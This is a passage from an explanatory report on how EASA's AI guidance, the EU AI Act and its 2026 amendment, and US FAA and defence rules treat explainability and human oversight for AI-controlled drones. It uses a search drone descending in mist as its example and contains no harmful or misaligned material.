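The rule is clear, and the operator can read it in a few seconds, but they can't judge from it whether this descent is appropriate. They may know that a power line crosses the slope at 35 metres, but they can't tell from the rule that the drone is descending to 30. "Descending to 30 m because visibility is 40 m (camera). Power lines not checked" would be more useful, though the operator would also need time to act on it.

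The objective on validity is harder to apply than it looks. If the rule came from a surrogate model, designers would need to report the surrogate's fidelity for descents into mist separately, because its average fidelity would not be enough.

An explanation can also describe the software correctly but the world incorrectly, as when the delivery drone reported that an occupied charging pad was free. This is a practical problem for EASA, because Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad among the uses of AI in drones. A designer who took validity to mean fidelity to the software could claim that such an explanation met the objective, but an operator deciding whether to let the drone land needs to know whether the pad is empty.

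Monitoring would help if the image were blurred or unlike those in training, but not if the software misread a clear image with high confidence.

### What Issue 3 asks of rule-based systems

Issue 3 treats only some rule-based systems as AI. It brings in logic- and knowledge-based systems, such as expert systems and reasoning engines, which Waller describes as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. According to mefby's summary, these differ from conventional programs, in which people wrote every rule by hand and can trace each one. The AI Act similarly excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

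The search drone's mist rule would therefore probably count as ordinary software if a programmer wrote it and the controller only executes it. EASA's AI objectives wouldn't apply to that rule, although the usual standards for aviation software and displays still could. If the visibility reading comes from a neural network, the objectives would apply to the network. The single sentence on the operator's screen would then combine a visibility reading from machine learning with a decision to descend made by conventional software.

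Other controllers are harder to classify, and their if-then format does not settle the question. The logic-based drones clearly use a knowledge base to infer whether a teammate has malfunctioned. A BDI agent that only looks up hand-written plans may be closer to ordinary software. The Toledo model consists of fuzzy rules, but its developers fitted them to flight data, so it is a form of machine learning. LETHA could reasonably count as a hybrid, because its rules are expressed in words but a genetic algorithm chose their conclusions.

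For learned systems, EASA wants evidence that the training data are correct, complete and representative. The same concern applies to the knowledge base of a knowledge-based system. An engineer can check that a rule is correct by reading it, but completeness is harder to check because, as with LETHA, reading the rules doesn't reveal a missing one.

Issue 3 also gives some weight to performance. According to mefby, EASA could lower the assurance it requires by one level for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but not for the most catastrophic failures. This limit could exclude a collision-avoidance system even if its measured benefit is large, because its failure can destroy two aircraft.

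### How the AI Act reaches drones

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk mainly when it serves as a safety component and the product needs an independent assessment. The requirements cover subjects including risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

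Drone makers do not apply most of these requirements directly. The EU's basic aviation regulation is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, where the entry concerns unmanned aircraft and their parts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that Section B systems follow their own sector's legislation for most purposes, and that this legislation is to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". Article 108 of the Act changes the basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components take the high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards such rules.

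The 2026 law also clarifies that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Assisting the user, improving performance or automating a task is not enough. A network that steers the search drone away from power lines would qualify, but one that lowers the drone to get a clearer picture might not, even though its mistake could cause the same collision. The stronger argument for including the second network would be that the original Act also counted components whose failure endangers people or property.

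Many drones also fall outside certification. EU rules divide drone flights into three categories by risk:

- Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation. They usually involve light drones that stay low and within the pilot's sight.
- Flights in the specific category normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment.
- Flights in the certified category carry the highest risk and require a certified drone.

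EASA refers to Article 40 of Delegated Regulation 2019/945 for the drones that need certification, which include those that carry people and large ones designed to fly over crowds. In the specific category, the risk assessment gives each operation a level from I to VI, and EASA must verify the relevant parts of the design at levels V and VI. A small search drone over an empty hillside would normally be well below level V, so EASA might never examine its explanations. EASA's coming AI rules could still affect the drone's maker, since EASA lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among the affected parties.

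The search drone may also be outside these rules because the basic aviation regulation excludes search and rescue that a public authority carries out or commissions. The regulation also excludes military, police and firefighting flights, but a country can choose to apply the EU rules to the non-military flights, including search and rescue. A mountain rescue service could therefore fly under national rules, while a company using the same drone to inspect power lines would be under EU rules. The AI Act separately excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

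Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law appeared on 24 July 2026 and would enter into force three days later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an information site, says the high-risk obligations are delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for products under Annex I. The 2028 date applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For drones, the practical date depends on when the EU adopts the aviation rules.

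### Criticism of EASA's approach

Researchers who have tried to apply the guidance find some of the evidence very hard to produce. EASA wants evidence that testing has left no safety gaps in the operational design domain, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this demand for completeness "a significant engineering hurdle". One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check how much data each box contains.

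The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Six conditions, such as visibility, wind, height, speed, light and slope, with ten ranges each, make a million boxes. At 6,000 decisions a flight, putting a decision in every box would take at least 167 flights, even if no two decisions fell into the same one. With 12 conditions, there would be a trillion boxes. Designers can exclude impossible combinations, but they have to justify each exclusion.

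This also limits what engineers can prove with an explanation. If a box for thick mist and strong wind contains no data, they don't know how the controller behaves there and can't measure how accurately a surrogate's rules describe it.

EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or processes for meeting them, so a company could use fuzzy rules, decision trees, attributions or a method developed later. But it may build an explanation system and learn only during approval that EASA doesn't accept its evidence of validity.

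EASA partly addressed this in Issue 2, where it planned to add methods as it learned from certification projects, industry standards and a research project called MLEAP. According to EASA's September 2026 paper, MLEAP dealt with robustness, how well models generalise, and whether data are complete and representative. These topics are directly relevant to the completeness problem but do not settle how to show that an explanation is valid. The agency's replies to the comments on NPA 2025-07 may go further when it publishes them.

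EASA also addresses concerns about burden through proportionality, the principle that the required effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A development tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output. For example, engineers could use an extracted decision tree to look for possible faults in a network, then confirm each one by testing the network itself. If they instead relied on the tree as proof that the network had no faults, EASA would expect them to qualify the tool.

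The September paper also acknowledges that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A designer who wants to show that operators can judge a decision from its explanation should therefore test them on bad decisions as well as good ones.

### How the US approach differs

The US Federal Aviation Administration covers explanations in less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, sets out principles instead of a list of explainability objectives. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn after that, and it warns against treating AI like a person. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming" for part of Level 2.

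An existing US rule for large aeroplanes addresses part of the same need without mentioning AI. It requires equipment that the crew use to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to allow the crew to intervene. The rule doesn't apply to a small search drone, but a designer could use it as a model. An operator who can predict that the drone will descend in mist is better prepared to stop it, even without knowing how it estimated the visibility.

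The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for the interface between people and autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones.

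These interface requirements concern the aircraft's status and control more than the reasons for its actions. A display that read "descending, 45 metres", with a clearly marked stop button, might satisfy them. Under EASA's objectives, the operator would also need enough information to judge whether the descent was a good idea.
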